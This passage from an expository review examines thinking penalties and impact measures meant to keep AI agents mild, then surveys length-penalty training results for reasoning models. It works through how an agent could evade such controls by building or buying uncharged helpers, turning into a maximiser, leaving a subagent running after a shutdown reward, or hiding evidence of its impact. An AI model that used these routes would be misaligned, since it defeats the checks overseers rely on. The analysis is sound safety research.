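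This affects the two results differently. The agent still has a motive to keep the penalty, because that only requires it to judge rewrites by its current goal. Everitt and colleagues call that part of their result "nearly tautological". But the conclusion that a perfect optimizer gains nothing by rewriting itself fails, as the example of the agent with the faster program showed. The bound for imperfect optimizers relies on discounting, which doesn't seem to need the assumption, so a similar bound may hold for a penalized agent. Tětek and colleagues don't prove one, and they leave utility functions that depend on self-modification to future research. They also suggest studying Ortega and colleagues' model of bounded rationality, in which the agent is penalized for departing from a default policy.

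The bound is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues say it doesn't imply that every such agent will do this badly. For misaligned agents, they also work out a case with random errors, in which the average loss is a quarter of the worst case. They give no such figure for imperfect optimizers, so the formula can't be used to predict how fast those agents will decline. Their model also leaves out human correction, which could stop the drift early. The bound is also small for short jobs. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, it is only 0.026 points at step 10.

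An agent can lose all value, as measured by its original objective, without escaping restraint. For example, it could rewrite itself until it does nothing, which would make it harmless. The theorem shows that an imperfect agent's original objective may stop governing its behaviour, but not whether the modified agent would think more or less.

### Limits on model capacity

Self-modification can also change how reliably an agent learns. In *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study an agent that learns rules from examples and can enlarge the family of rules it chooses from. They measure the family's capacity by its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of examples it can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes above some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1 because they can label any single number yes or no, but can't label the smaller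 of two numbers yes and the larger one no.

Learning theory guarantees that, with enough examples, a learner will do nearly as well on new cases as the best rule in its family, whatever distribution the cases come from. The number of examples it needs grows with the family's VC dimension, a measure of capacity. Wang and colleagues prove that this guarantee holds under self-modification only if the capacity the agent can reach has a fixed limit. Without a limit, no number of examples is enough for every model the agent might become.

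Wang and colleagues also prove that some agents' capacity will eventually exceed any limit. This happens when an agent's utility rewards both fitting its existing data and having more capacity, and the agent can always add one unit of capacity without fitting the data any worse. The agent accepts every such edit, so its capacity keeps growing. A thinking penalty would have the opposite sign from the capacity bonus, but they warn that even without a bonus, an agent's capacity can outgrow its data if nothing stops it from adding more.

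A price on capacity could limit how large the agent's model grows, provided the reward is bounded. Suppose the agent's fit is always between 0 and 1, and its score falls by λ for each unit of VC dimension. It accepts an edit only if fit improves by more than the extra charge. Fit can improve by at most 1 in total, so capacity can rise by at most 1/λ, or 100 units if λ is 0.01.

That still isn't enough for the guarantee. In a later version of their proofs, Wang and colleagues require a limit on the capacity of all the reachable models taken together. A family with a single rule has a VC dimension of 0, but an agent that can move freely among infinitely many such families can fit anything. The work has since appeared in a journal as *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2026).

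Wang and colleagues propose a "Two-Gate" rule for approving edits. An edit must reduce the error on held-out data by a set margin, and the new model must stay within a capacity limit that depends on how much data the agent has. With high probability, every approved edit lowers the agent's error on new cases by at least τ, which also limits the number of edits. If the error starts at 0.30, can't go below 0.10, and must fall by at least 0.02 each time, the agent can make at most ten edits.

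Two numerical experiments tested the Two-Gate rule. In the first, the learner could change its family of rules. With the Two-Gate rule, it accepted a few early edits and then stopped, with a test loss of 0.350. Without it, the learner kept adding capacity and ended with a loss of 0.409, about 17% higher. In the second, the family of rules was fixed, but the learner could keep adjusting its parameters. A preset budget on the total size of the adjustments kept the gap between training and test performance small. Without a budget, the gap was larger and persisted. Both experiments support the theory about overfitting. However, the researchers programmed the policies being compared, so the results don't show what an agent would choose for itself. The experiments also measured accuracy on new data, not restraint.

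Capacity in this sense also doesn't depend on a program's speed, because the theory is about how many examples a learner needs, not how long it takes to compute. Rewriting the ticket agent's program to run a hundred times faster would leave its VC dimension unchanged, so the Two-Gate rule's capacity limit wouldn't block the rewrite.

Self-modification can also lower capability. Wang and colleagues show that a learner that moves to a machine with a fixed amount of memory can lose the ability to learn even simple threshold rules. A charge for memory could push an agent in that direction. If the charge for storing a skill is 0.01 points a day and the skill earns 1 point about once a year, the agent does better to delete it. Deleting a skill, unlike leaving it unused, is a real loss of capability, but the loss lasts only as long as the agent has no reason to learn the skill again and no way to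 do so.

Uncontrolled growth in capacity could also make an agent harder to correct. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), a position paper that builds on this work, points out that human feedback is itself training data. If its capacity is too large relative to the feedback, the agent may fit every correction and still fail to generalize to new cases. If a designer later adjusted a thinking penalty through further training, the adjustment might then hold only in the situations that the training covered.

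The Two-Gate rule can fail in the same way as a price, because the agent might edit the rule itself. The later proofs by Wang and colleagues therefore require that the agent either can't change the gate or can change it only in ways that preserve the same capacity limit.

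## The delegation argument: thinking done by helpers and successors

An agent can avoid the penalty on thinking by getting something else to think for it, without changing its own program or the penalty rate. The penalty counts only the agent's own thinking, so a tool, helper or successor can do any amount of thinking without lowering the agent's score. If the agent can build a strong helper with a small enough penalty, building one is its best plan.

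With a charge of 0.02 points per plan examined, the ticket-buying agent nets 0.8 points per decision. A helper that examines a million plans without being charged would find one that scores almost exactly 1.0, so the agent gains about 0.2 points on every decision it delegates. If building the helper takes 10 points off the agent's score, the agent breaks even after 50 decisions and gains from every later one.

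The agent had a reason not to set the penalty on its own thinking to zero, because its current objective would still count all the thinking its future self did. That reason doesn't apply to using a helper, because the objective never counts the helper's thinking.

Raising the price can make delegation more or less attractive, depending on where the helper comes from:

| Price per plan | Gain per decision from a helper | Break-even if designing the helper takes as much thinking as examining 500 plans | Break-even if a ready-made helper costs 10 points |
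|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 25 decisions | 100 decisions |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 50 decisions | 50 decisions |
| 0.08 | 0.4 | 100 decisions | 25 decisions |

A high charge for thinking discourages an agent from designing its own helper, because the design work is charged at the same rate as its other thinking. But the same charge gives the agent more reason to buy a helper if it can.

Stuart Armstrong, who worked on AI safety at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applies the argument to caps in *The subagent problem is really hard*. An AI with a limited number of computer cycles can create a subagent, another agent that does its work, without giving it the same limit. This works only if the AI can create the subagent within its own limit. A cap of 50 plans per decision would stop the ticket agent from designing its helper in a single decision, but the agent could spread the work over ten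 decisions if it can save its notes.

One commenter on Armstrong's essay objects that humans are intelligent and still find it very hard to build agents that share their goals. Another replies that people would be much better at it if they could copy and modify their own brains, as a program might. The objection is also weaker where an agent can buy existing helpers instead of building them.

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) describes an early version of this escape. Omohundro expects that a capable system given a revulsion to changing its own code would treat the revulsion as one more problem to solve, perhaps by building "proxy agents" to run the computations it can't run itself. That argument assumes the system still wants whatever the revulsion blocks. A thinking penalty removes the agent's desire to think more, but the agent still wants the results of thinking.

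### From satisficer to maximiser

Armstrong made a related claim in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). His example is an agent that wants an expected total of at least nine paperclips, so it is content once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. A maximiser in its place would expect to make at least as many, so the satisficer can meet its target by turning itself into a maximiser. This may be easier than following its original plan if that plan was complicated.

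Several commenters reply that such an agent is indifferent to becoming a maximiser. Once it expects 9 paperclips, it has nothing to gain by changing, so what it does depends on how it breaks ties. Armstrong answers that remaining a satisficer may not meet the target. A commenter illustrates this with Sally, a satisficer on a game show. If Sally loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9 or turn them down and get 10. She knows she would take the 9, so she expects 8.5 on average, which is below her target of 9. As a maximiser she would hold out for 10 and expect 9. She therefore has to rewrite herself to reach the target, unless she commits to a whole strategy before the toss, in which case she is acting as a maximiser anyway.

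An agent charged for its own thinking maximizes R − λC and resembles a satisficer only because searching lowers its score. It prefers to have a helper that would raise its score overall and to avoid one that would lower it, so we can't rely on indifference for protection.

Arbital adds that a satisficer could become a maximiser gradually, because at many points in its thinking, picking the best option is as easy as picking a random good one. It concludes that a satisficer is sure to stay mild only if it does all its thinking with fixed, known methods and builds nothing that computes more than a pocket calculator.

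Other designs give the agent a reason to reject a maximiser. *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* describes an agent that tries to keep its expected score between a lower and an upper bound. The agent wouldn't maximise the score, because that might overshoot the upper bound. It could still become a maximiser of something else, such as the chance of landing between the bounds. Armstrong says the design has no direct use.

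A quantilizer also has some protection, because it limits how much more likely any action can become. If people in its position would build a powerful optimizer one time in a billion, a quantilizer that picks from the top thousandth would do so at most one time in a million.

### Stable goals and unstable mildness

In *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, Kinniment suggests that an agent penalised for its own thinking might be reflectively stable by default. Such an agent is an ordinary maximiser with that penalty in its objective, so unlike a satisficer or quantilizer, it has no special way of choosing that it could lose.

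Whether Kinniment is right depends on which aspect of the agent has to stay the same. The reference entry *Reflective stability* calls an agent stable in some respect if it would build only successors that think similarly in that respect. An agent penalized for its own thinking may well be stable in its goal but not in its mildness. Suppose it builds a successor with exactly the same goal, R − λC, where C still means the first agent's thinking. The successor can then search without limit and without penalty.

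A designer could define C as the thinking of whichever program is running, so that an exact copy would be charged for its own thinking. This would block self-copying, which is probably the easiest way for a program to get a helper. The original agent would still do better with an uncharged helper, so it has a reason to build or buy one if the benefit outweighs the extra trouble.

### Whether a lazy agent would look for the escape

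Kinniment accepts that an agent could escape a poorly defined penalty by delegating, but replies that the penalty might keep the agent from discovering this escape. Until the agent delegates, it is still penalized for its thinking, so it takes the first plan that is good enough. If many ordinary plans are good enough, it will probably take one of those and never find a plan that involves a helper.

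This protection becomes less reliable as the agent takes more steps. If the agent has a 0.1% chance of escaping at each step, the chance that it hasn't escaped is 37% after 1,000 steps and 0.7% after 5,000. For a 99% chance of no escape in 5,000 steps, the chance per step would have to be about 2 in a million. Kinniment says a designer would need a very low chance per step, a limited number of steps, or some additional safeguard.

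The reply also assumes that the agent doesn't know how much it could gain from an escape. The ticket agent accepts one plan in five, so a 0.1% chance per decision means that one plan in 5,000 is an escape. Suppose the agent knows this and expects to make 5,000 more decisions. A helper would save it 1,000 points in total, and building one would use up 10. Finding a plan for one would mean searching 5,000 plans on average, at a charge of 100 points. The agent would gain about 890 points, so it does better to search for the escape on purpose. With fewer than 550 decisions left, the charges for searching and building would exceed the savings. Short jobs therefore protect against deliberate escapes as well as accidental ones.

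If the agent completely escapes the penalty on thinking even once, it is no longer restrained, because only the penalty kept it mild. At the next step it searches as hard as any other maximiser, and nothing in its objective favours going back.

Partial escapes can build on each other. If the ticket agent finds a way to halve its charge per plan, its threshold rises from 0.8 to 0.86. It then accepts fewer ordinary plans, so a larger share of the plans it accepts are escapes. Its chance of choosing an escape rises from 0.10% to 0.14% per decision, and after ten halvings it is about 3.2%. Kinniment warns that this feedback could cause sudden changes in behaviour that are hard to predict, and doesn't expect a simple version of the penalty to keep real agents mild.

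### Charging for all the computation an agent causes

The most direct fix is to charge the agent for its helpers' thinking as well as its own. Arbital suggests that building a helper could still count as mild if the helper is equally mild. But the designer then has to decide which computation the agent is responsible for.

Human thinking is especially difficult to account for. Suppose an agent sends an engineer a design, and the engineer spends an hour checking it. If the penalty includes the engineer's thinking, the agent scores higher when nobody checks its work. But if human thinking is exempt, the agent can pass its hardest problems to people. The penalty also must not reward the agent for reducing computation elsewhere, or the agent could raise its score by shutting down other people's computers.

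Even without humans, it is hard to say what counts as a helper. In *The subagent problem is really hard*, Armstrong asks whether a corporation, an employee, or a thousand pieces of code that occasionally exchange messages would count. Water running through a pile of rocks could be a work of art or a slow computer. Armstrong's best attempt defines subagents as intelligences that plan and react to events, but an AI could then build helpers that don't "react" in that sense. *Tackling the subagent problem* points out that any gap in the definition gives the AI a reason to build a helper the definition doesn't cover.

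*Tackling the subagent problem* also tries to identify helpers by how much information they process. In its example, a paperclip lies behind one of a hundred doors, and opening one door seals the others. An AI has to program a robot to fetch the paperclip, and the right door is announced only after the programming is done. A robot that picks a door at random succeeds 1% of the time, while one that listens to the announcement always succeeds. That difference could measure the robot's thinking.

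But if a guard blocks the doors, the robot could either talk its way past, which takes a lot of information processing, or set off a neutron bomb, which takes very little. A penalty on information processing would favour the bomb. Armstrong expects the approach to fail without some further idea.

If a designer solved the attribution problem, the agent would have no reason to delegate just to avoid the charge. Even with the charge, though, it would still think harder whenever the stakes rose.

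### Charging for time and rewarding shutdown

A charge on physical time avoids the attribution problem but undercounts work done in parallel. *The Orchestrator's Tax*, an article about delegating work to software agents, describes three tasks that took about twelve minutes in parallel instead of around twenty-five in sequence. At a fixed rate per minute, the total charge would have fallen by about half, even though each helper had to read the files and work out its task separately.

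A time charge would still limit how long a job takes, but it gives a helper no reason to stop when the job is over. If the agent were rewarded only for what it had achieved by its chosen finishing time, it would have one less motive to leave a helper behind, since later gains would not be rewarded. The agent could still build a helper to finish sooner, and that helper might keep running afterwards.

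Rewarding the agent for switching itself off has a similar gap. Armstrong notes that an AI with a motive to shut itself down has no reason to give its subagents the same motive. It could build a subagent, switch itself off and collect the reward while the subagent continued the work.

A designer might instead require that the AI's influence disappear if the AI stops. *Tackling the subagent problem* describes how an AI could satisfy this rule by building powerful helpers that would keep working unless someone destroyed the AI, in which case they would undo their work. A shutdown reward that covered every helper would stop the thinking once the job was done, but it wouldn't limit how much thinking happened before then.

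### Penalizing what helpers do

A designer could penalize helpers' effects on the world instead of their thinking. Like the thinking penalty, many such impact measures fail because they refer to one particular agent. *Appendix*, another of Armstrong's essays, shows this with a robot in a long corridor. The robot earns a reward when any robot presses a blue button at the far end. Any robot that enters one of the alcoves along the way permanently gains the ability to teleport, which represents great power.

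To discourage this, the designer adds a red button that a robot can reach only by teleporting, and penalizes any change in how quickly the first robot could reach it if it tried. The first robot starts two moves from an alcove. If the penalty is large enough, it zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest alcove, and never learns to teleport.

The measure fails once the robot can build a second robot from nearby parts. The first robot stays two moves from an alcove while it builds, so it incurs no penalty. It then stands still while the second robot enters the alcove and teleports to the blue button. The second robot can have the same goal as the first, because the penalty in that goal refers only to what the first robot could do.

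Switching on a powerful helper might itself change what the first robot could do. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes how the robot can avoid this when the measure compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The robot programs its helper to wait two turns before acting, so switching it on doesn't change what the first robot could achieve straight away. From then on the first robot does nothing, which never incurs a penalty. A thinking penalty that counted only the computation an action causes in the next few seconds would have the same weakness, since the agent could put its helper on a timer.

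Comparing the world with one in which the first robot had never acted works better, but it still lets the helper become more powerful than the first robot could. It also creates an incentive to build helpers that nobody controls. If the helper obeyed orders, the first robot could have it press the red button, and the measure would penalize that ability as an increase in the first robot's power.

The designer can't easily fix this by asking what the helper could do, because the helper might not make choices. Armstrong's example is a boulder already rolling towards the blue button. It makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn, and a robot with fixed programming raises the same difficulty.

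Some measures hold up better. With the same never-acted comparison, Armstrong finds that building a helper doesn't get round a penalty for *losing* the ability to reach many different states of the world. Nor does it get round a measure that looks at the state of the world without asking who changed it. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose one of this type. Their AI maximizes

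U = u − μR,

where u is the score for the task, μ sets the strength of the penalty, and R is the AI's impact. To estimate R, the AI compares the likely state of the world if it is switched on with the likely state if it isn't, using perhaps billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. A helper that took over the world would disturb many of these facts, so its effects would count whether or not anyone recognized it as a helper. Armstrong and Levinstein also put an upper limit on u, so that no gain on the task can outweigh a large enough impact.

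Choosing μ is difficult. A designer could start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the AI might go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. They also describe a version that measures how much future evidence an observer would need to tell whether the AI had ever been switched on. In *The subagent problem is really hard*, Armstrong calls this approach probably the most promising for controlling subagents, since a surviving subagent would be evidence that the AI had been on. But it also rewards the AI for destroying or hiding such evidence.

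If an impact measure of this kind worked, it would limit what helpers do no matter how much they think, and most of the safety would come from the measure. A thinking penalty could still help by discouraging the agent from searching for flaws in the measure, but only while the agent couldn't give that search to a helper whose thinking isn't penalized.

A designer could also restrict the agent's actions so that it can't create a helper. For example, a program that can only output chess moves can't build or hire one. The restriction becomes harder to maintain as the agent becomes more useful, because an agent that can write advice might persuade a reader to build the helper for it.

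## Training experiments: whether a compute penalty lowers capability

Most language models can't rewrite their own programs, but their developers change them thousands of times during training. If developers penalise computation during training, the penalty helps determine what the system can do as well as how much computation it uses. Researchers have run many such experiments, nearly all to save money, and none of the training studies described here aimed to make a system weak. Researchers look for settings that preserve accuracy and drop the ones that don't, so their published results favour penalties that leave capability intact.

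### How the charge enters training

In 2016 Alex Graves of Google DeepMind introduced adaptive computation time, which lets a neural network learn how many steps to take on each input. After every step the network produces a halting score between 0 and 1, and it moves on once the scores add up to almost 1. Training minimizes the network's error plus a penalty, τ, times the number of steps, with a small extra term that makes the count vary smoothly so that training can adjust it gradually. On artificial tasks, such as checking whether a list contains an odd number of ones, the extra steps greatly improved accuracy. On Wikipedia text they helped little, though the network took more steps where the next character was hard to predict. The results were sensitive to τ.

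PonderNet, which Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2021, makes halting random. Training penalizes the KL divergence between the network's stopping pattern and a standard distribution whose average number of steps the designer chooses. After training on small odd-or-even problems, PonderNet was almost perfect on larger ones, where Graves's method did no better than guessing. It also took more steps on the larger problems, so the penalty hadn't removed its ability to think longer when a problem needed it.

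Both methods count steps inside the network. For reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, developers usually count tokens instead. They train these models by reinforcement learning: the model attempts problems with known answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A length penalty lowers the reward as the written output grows. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the simplest form:

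reward = 1 − γL if the answer is correct, and 0 if it is wrong.

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 − γL, where L is the number of tokens and γ is the penalty per token, and a wrong answer earns nothing. A model can answer in 500 tokens or in 5,000. On an easy question, the short answer is right 90% of the time and the long one 95%. On a hard question, the figures are 5% and 60%. If γ is 0.00002, the short answer has the higher expected reward on the easy question (0.89 against 0.86), and the long one has the higher expected reward on the hard question (0.54 against 0.05). If γ is 0.0002, even a correct 5,000-token answer earns nothing, so the model does best to answer both questions briefly, and its accuracy on the hard one falls from 60% to 5%.

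A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), weakens the designer's control over this penalty's effect. The model writes several answers to each question. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group has two correct answers, one of 1,000 tokens and one of 2,000. With a penalty of γ per token, their rewards differ by 1,000γ, but the division cancels γ, so the short answer scores +1 and the long one −1 for any positive γ. On questions that the model always gets right, a tiny penalty therefore favours short answers about as strongly as a large one.

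The length penalty applies only during training, and afterward only the habits it produced remain. Higher stakes therefore can't make the model think longer in the way they do with an agent that still weighs reward against a compute penalty.

### Shorter answers at the same accuracy

*DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a study from the chip maker NVIDIA, trained two small versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on 40,000 competition-level maths problems. The length penalty was a simple cutoff. A correct answer earned 1 point if the whole response fitted within 4,000 tokens, and any longer response earned nothing. This limit applied only during training, and the researchers later tested the models with room for 32,000 tokens.

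Average output length fell by 77% for the smaller model and 69% for the larger one, and accuracy rose for both on all five maths benchmarks. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for school students, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 29.8% to 34.4% while it wrote about a fifth as much. The larger model's accuracy rose from 55.4% to 55.6%.

Earlier attempts with the same kind of limit had lost accuracy. Liu and colleagues blame the optimization and identify three faults in it:

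- A tight limit makes rewards noisier, because it gives zero to many responses that were on their way to a correct answer. GRPO's division within each small group turns that noise into biased updates. The researchers divided by the spread of the whole training batch instead.
- Standard methods ignore updates that would change a token's probability too much in one go. The ignored tokens were often rare words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which open a new line of reasoning. The researchers loosened this limit on upward changes.
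- Early in training, all 16 responses scored zero on about half of the questions. Later, all 16 were correct on nearly 40% of them. Neither kind of question shows the model what to do differently within the limit, so the researchers discarded both.

With plain GRPO, accuracy on the AIME kept falling as the responses got shorter. Batch-wide division stopped the fall, and all three changes together recovered all the lost accuracy. The researchers then tried several more elaborate length penalties with the same training recipe. Each balanced length and accuracy differently, but none gave a better trade-off than the simple limit.

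The shorter answers also left time for more attempts. The trained 7B model could write 256 responses in parallel in 85 seconds, while the original model took 93 seconds to write one. Liu and colleagues describe this as a gain of 27 or 28% in accuracy for the same thinking time. They are comparing the chance that at least one of the 256 responses is right, 83.3%, with the original model's accuracy on a single response, 55.4%. To benefit from the gain, a user would need some way to recognize the correct response.

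The original model also reached 83.3% with 16 attempts, but it took 221 seconds, so the trained model was still 62% faster. The trained model used 256 attempts, which suggests that each short attempt was less likely to solve the hardest problems.

Comparing a trained model with its original can also hide a loss, because reinforcement learning on maths problems raises accuracy by itself. A better comparison is with the same model trained without the tight limit. *SIRI* (Wen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives results for the same 1.5B model after training on the same collection of problems with limits of 8,000 and then 16,000 tokens. Its AIME accuracy rose from 28.2% to 42.8%, a gain of 14.6 points, compared with 4.6 points under NVIDIA's tighter limit. At 7B, the gains were 4.1 points with the looser limits and 0.2 points with NVIDIA's. The two studies differ in their test settings and training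 schedules, so the gap is only a rough estimate of the loss, but it suggests that the tight limit prevented some of the improvement that training would otherwise have produced.

### Losses on hard and unfamiliar problems

Other penalties lowered accuracy. The L1 method asks the model to think for a stated number of tokens and penalizes it for using more or fewer. *CODA* (2026) gives the penalty as 0.0003 points per token, so missing the target by about 3,300 tokens cancels the reward for a correct answer. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared L1 with a new method that estimates how much each stretch of reasoning raises the probability of the correct answer and puts most of the penalty on the stretches that raise it least. *PACE* (Feng, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared a uniform penalty with one that adjusts to difficulty.

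All of these studies used the same 7B model, although their measurements of the original model differ slightly. The output figures are averages over each study's own benchmarks. MATH is a collection of easier contest problems.

| Penalty | Tested by | Change in output | AIME 2024 accuracy | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000-token limit, improved training | Liu and colleagues | −69% | 55.4% → 55.6% | 93.6% → 94.2% |
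| L1, exact target length | Li and colleagues | −59% | 52.3% → 43.5% | 93.0% → 91.9% |
| Charge on unhelpful steps | Li and colleagues | −50% | 52.3% → 56.5% | 93.0% → 93.6% |
| Uniform penalty | Feng and colleagues | −40% | 52.7% → 51.9% | 92.8% → 88.5% |
| Penalty adjusted to difficulty | Feng and colleagues | −56% | 52.7% → 52.7% | 92.8% → 93.1% |

How much the output shrinks doesn't predict how much accuracy falls. The uniform penalty shortened output the least but still lowered accuracy, while the adjusted penalty shortened it more without lowering accuracy. Most of L1's accuracy loss was on the harder test.

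The effect of a penalty also depends on problem difficulty within a single benchmark. Feng and colleagues split 500 MATH problems into an easier group, which the model solved more than three quarters of the time, and a harder group containing the rest. As training under a uniform penalty went on, accuracy stayed high on the easier problems but dropped sharply on the harder ones. In one case, the model cut its working from 258 tokens to 28 and skipped steps it needed.

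Their remedy is to multiply the penalty by 1 − cos(πρ/2), where ρ is the model's success rate on a question. The multiplier is 1 for a question the model always solves, 0.29 for one it solves half the time, and 0.08 for one it solves a quarter of the time. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) relaxes its length penalty on hard problems in a similar way. These adjustments help make a product efficient, but they weaken the penalty on hard problems, where a designer who wants a limited system would need it.

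*Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) is one of two studies that varied the strength of the limit. A 1.5B model trained under its tightest token budget scored 86.6% on 500 MATH problems and 61.1% on a set of Olympiad problems. With a budget of 6,144 tokens, it scored 88.8% and 63.4%. The tightest budget lowered accuracy by about 2 points on both sets, even though the Olympiad problems are harder.

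In the other sweep, *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) trained models on maths with different caps on the length of their reasoning. On problems like those in training, accuracy stopped improving once the cap reached 256 tokens. On unfamiliar kinds of problem, it kept rising as the cap rose towards 4,096. The pattern was the same when every model could write 4,096 tokens in the test, so the difference came mainly from training. A developer who tested only familiar problems would miss the capability lost by training with a 256-token cap.

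### Where the ability goes

The easiest way for a model to reduce a penalty on its output is to cut text that wasn't helping. If the penalty removes only such text, it reduces effort without lowering capability. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined about 6,000 responses from a 1.5B reasoning model in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* and found that wrong answers contained twice as many words such as "wait" and "however" as correct ones. When they blocked these words, responses got about 1,000 tokens shorter and accuracy barely changed at any of the five difficulty levels in their 500 MATH problems.

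Penalizing the wrong words can lengthen a model's reasoning and lower its accuracy. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) studied quantized models, whose parameters are stored less precisely to save memory. The researchers lowered the probability of chosen words as the models wrote, without further training. Penalizing 50 hesitation words shortened the reasoning by 12–23%, and accuracy stayed the same or improved on average. Penalizing the mathematical and formatting tokens on which the quantized and original models agreed most lengthened the reasoning by up to 41% and lowered accuracy by up to 9.5%.

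A model can also learn to reason in fewer tokens, so a falling token count does not necessarily mean that it is becoming less capable. After NVIDIA's training, the 7B model's AIME responses averaged 118 steps instead of 461, and each step was slightly shorter. Wen and colleagues alternately tightened and loosened the limit on a 1.5B model. At the ends of three successive tight phases, its AIME responses averaged 8,065, 7,266 and 7,093 tokens, while its accuracy rose from 33.3% to 38.1% and then 40.4%.

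Training can teach a model to do some of its work without writing it out. In 2024 Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber trained GPT-2 Small, an early language model, to multiply with written working, then removed the working a little at a time. The finished model multiplied two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing any intermediate steps. Standard training without written working failed beyond four digits. The researchers didn't use a length penalty, but such a penalty can miss this kind of work, because the network learned to multiply in its internal layers, which a token count doesn't measure. Halpern and Pass give players a similar advantage by charging them for running a program but not for finding it.

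A penalty on the length of each response also doesn't limit how many responses a user can request, and a model can solve more problems in several attempts than in one. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Zhou and Hu, 2026) tested a penalty that was slightly lower for text that sets up a problem and slightly higher for exact repetition. The resulting model wrote 3% less than a model trained under an ordinary per-token penalty and had the same single-answer accuracy, about 62%. But it solved 87.7% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 86.1% for the other model.

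### Lifting the limit

If a penalty lowers only effort, a model trained under it should catch up with the original model when given more room to write. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that this often doesn't happen. Models trained under rigid budgets couldn't make good use of extra tokens on complex problems and fell back on truncated reasoning. The paper calls this "length-overfitting".

In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small reasoning model, on maths problems with a limit of 4,000 tokens, then compared it with the original model on AIME problems. The trained model scored 34.8 percentage points higher than the original when both were allowed 4,000 tokens, but 30.2 points lower when both were allowed 64,000. With the larger allowance, the original used about 27,000 tokens on average and the trained model used about 5,000. Two other small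 models, Gemma4-E2B and Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, showed the same reversal.

The researchers also trained Qwen with an 8,000-token limit and changed one part of the training at a time. The table gives AIME accuracy for each version at four test allowances. The last two rows show models trained to imitate selected examples instead of with reinforcement learning.

| Training | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
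|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.2% | 34.2% | 65.4% | 78.8% |
| 8,000-token limit | 50.4% | 56.5% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| Limit, with an extra penalty near the end | 44.2% | 49.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Limit, with a charge for departing from the original | 32.4% | 57.5% | 69.4% | 70.1% |
| Limit, then a forced answer | 7.0% | 31.6% | 66.1% | 77.2% |
| Examples that ended naturally within 4,000 tokens | 7.8% | 30.3% | 63.5% | 83.0% |
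| Longer examples cut off at 4,000 tokens | 18.5% | 26.1% | 37.7% | 40.4% |

The last two rows show that short examples aren't harmful in themselves. A model that imitated reasoning that had finished early could still think for longer, while one that imitated cut-off reasoning lost about half its accuracy at 64,000 tokens. A limit also did less damage on easy training problems, where the model's reasoning usually fitted within it. A limit therefore seems to lower capability most effectively when it regularly interrupts work the model needs to do.

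The loss varied by subject. With 64,000 tokens, the version trained with a 4,000-token limit was about 9 points behind the original on graduate-level science questions and on programming. The version trained with an 8,000-token limit was 2.2 points behind on science and 1.0 on programming. Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest that these tasks often need less extended reasoning than the AIME.

The researchers also tried to recover the missing ability without retraining. Each time the 4,000-token model finished, they deleted its answer, added the word "Wait" and made it continue, up to four times. With the 64,000-token allowance, its AIME accuracy didn't change. They conclude that training had compressed the model's reasoning rather than merely teaching it to stop early. However, the extra text came to only about 2,600 tokens, far less than the original model used, so a better method might still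 recover the ability.

This result is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's, in which a 4,000-token limit did no apparent damage at an allowance of 32,000 tokens. The starting models may explain part of the difference. The DeepSeek models had more room to improve through reinforcement learning, which could have offset a loss, while Qwen3.5-4B already used long reasoning very well and so had more capability to lose. The training recipes also differed, since Zavidnyi and colleagues changed one ingredient at a time and Liu and colleagues changed three together.

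Further training can undo at least part of the restriction. When Wen and colleagues raised the limit again after the third tight phase, their 1.5B model's AIME score rose from 40.4% to 43.6% within 320 training steps. Its responses grew from about 7,100 tokens to 10,000, and the word "wait" became common again. Lowering the limit gradually worked better than cutting it suddenly, which caused a sharp drop in accuracy. The Kimi developers likewise alternate between phases with and without a token budget. They report 25–30% fewer tokens with a negligible effect on performance.

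Someone who still has the original model may not even need to retrain to recover the lost accuracy. Training another model, Nemotron-8B, with NVIDIA's method lowered its AIME accuracy from 66.4% to 63.5%. Liu and colleagues took the largest quarter of the resulting parameter changes, shrank them by 30%, and added them to the original model. The merged model scored 66.7% and still wrote 46% less than the original. A reduction in capability may therefore last while a model's parameters stay fixed, but a developer who can change them has several ways to reverse it.

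### Charging for bits

A charge for information can make an agent more dependable. Robust Predictable Control, a method that Benjamin Eysenbach, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Sergey Levine introduced in 2021, trains simulated robots to act on as few bits from their sensors as possible. An encoder turns each observation s into a compressed code z. Before the observation arrives, a second network predicts the code from the previous code z₀ and the agent's action a. At each step the agent earns

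r − λ ln[φ(z|s) / m(z|z₀,a)],

where r is the task reward, φ is the probability that the encoder gives to the new code, and m is the probability that the predictor gave it. On average, the logarithm is the KL divergence between what the agent perceives and what it expected. Observations that match the prediction add nothing to the charge.

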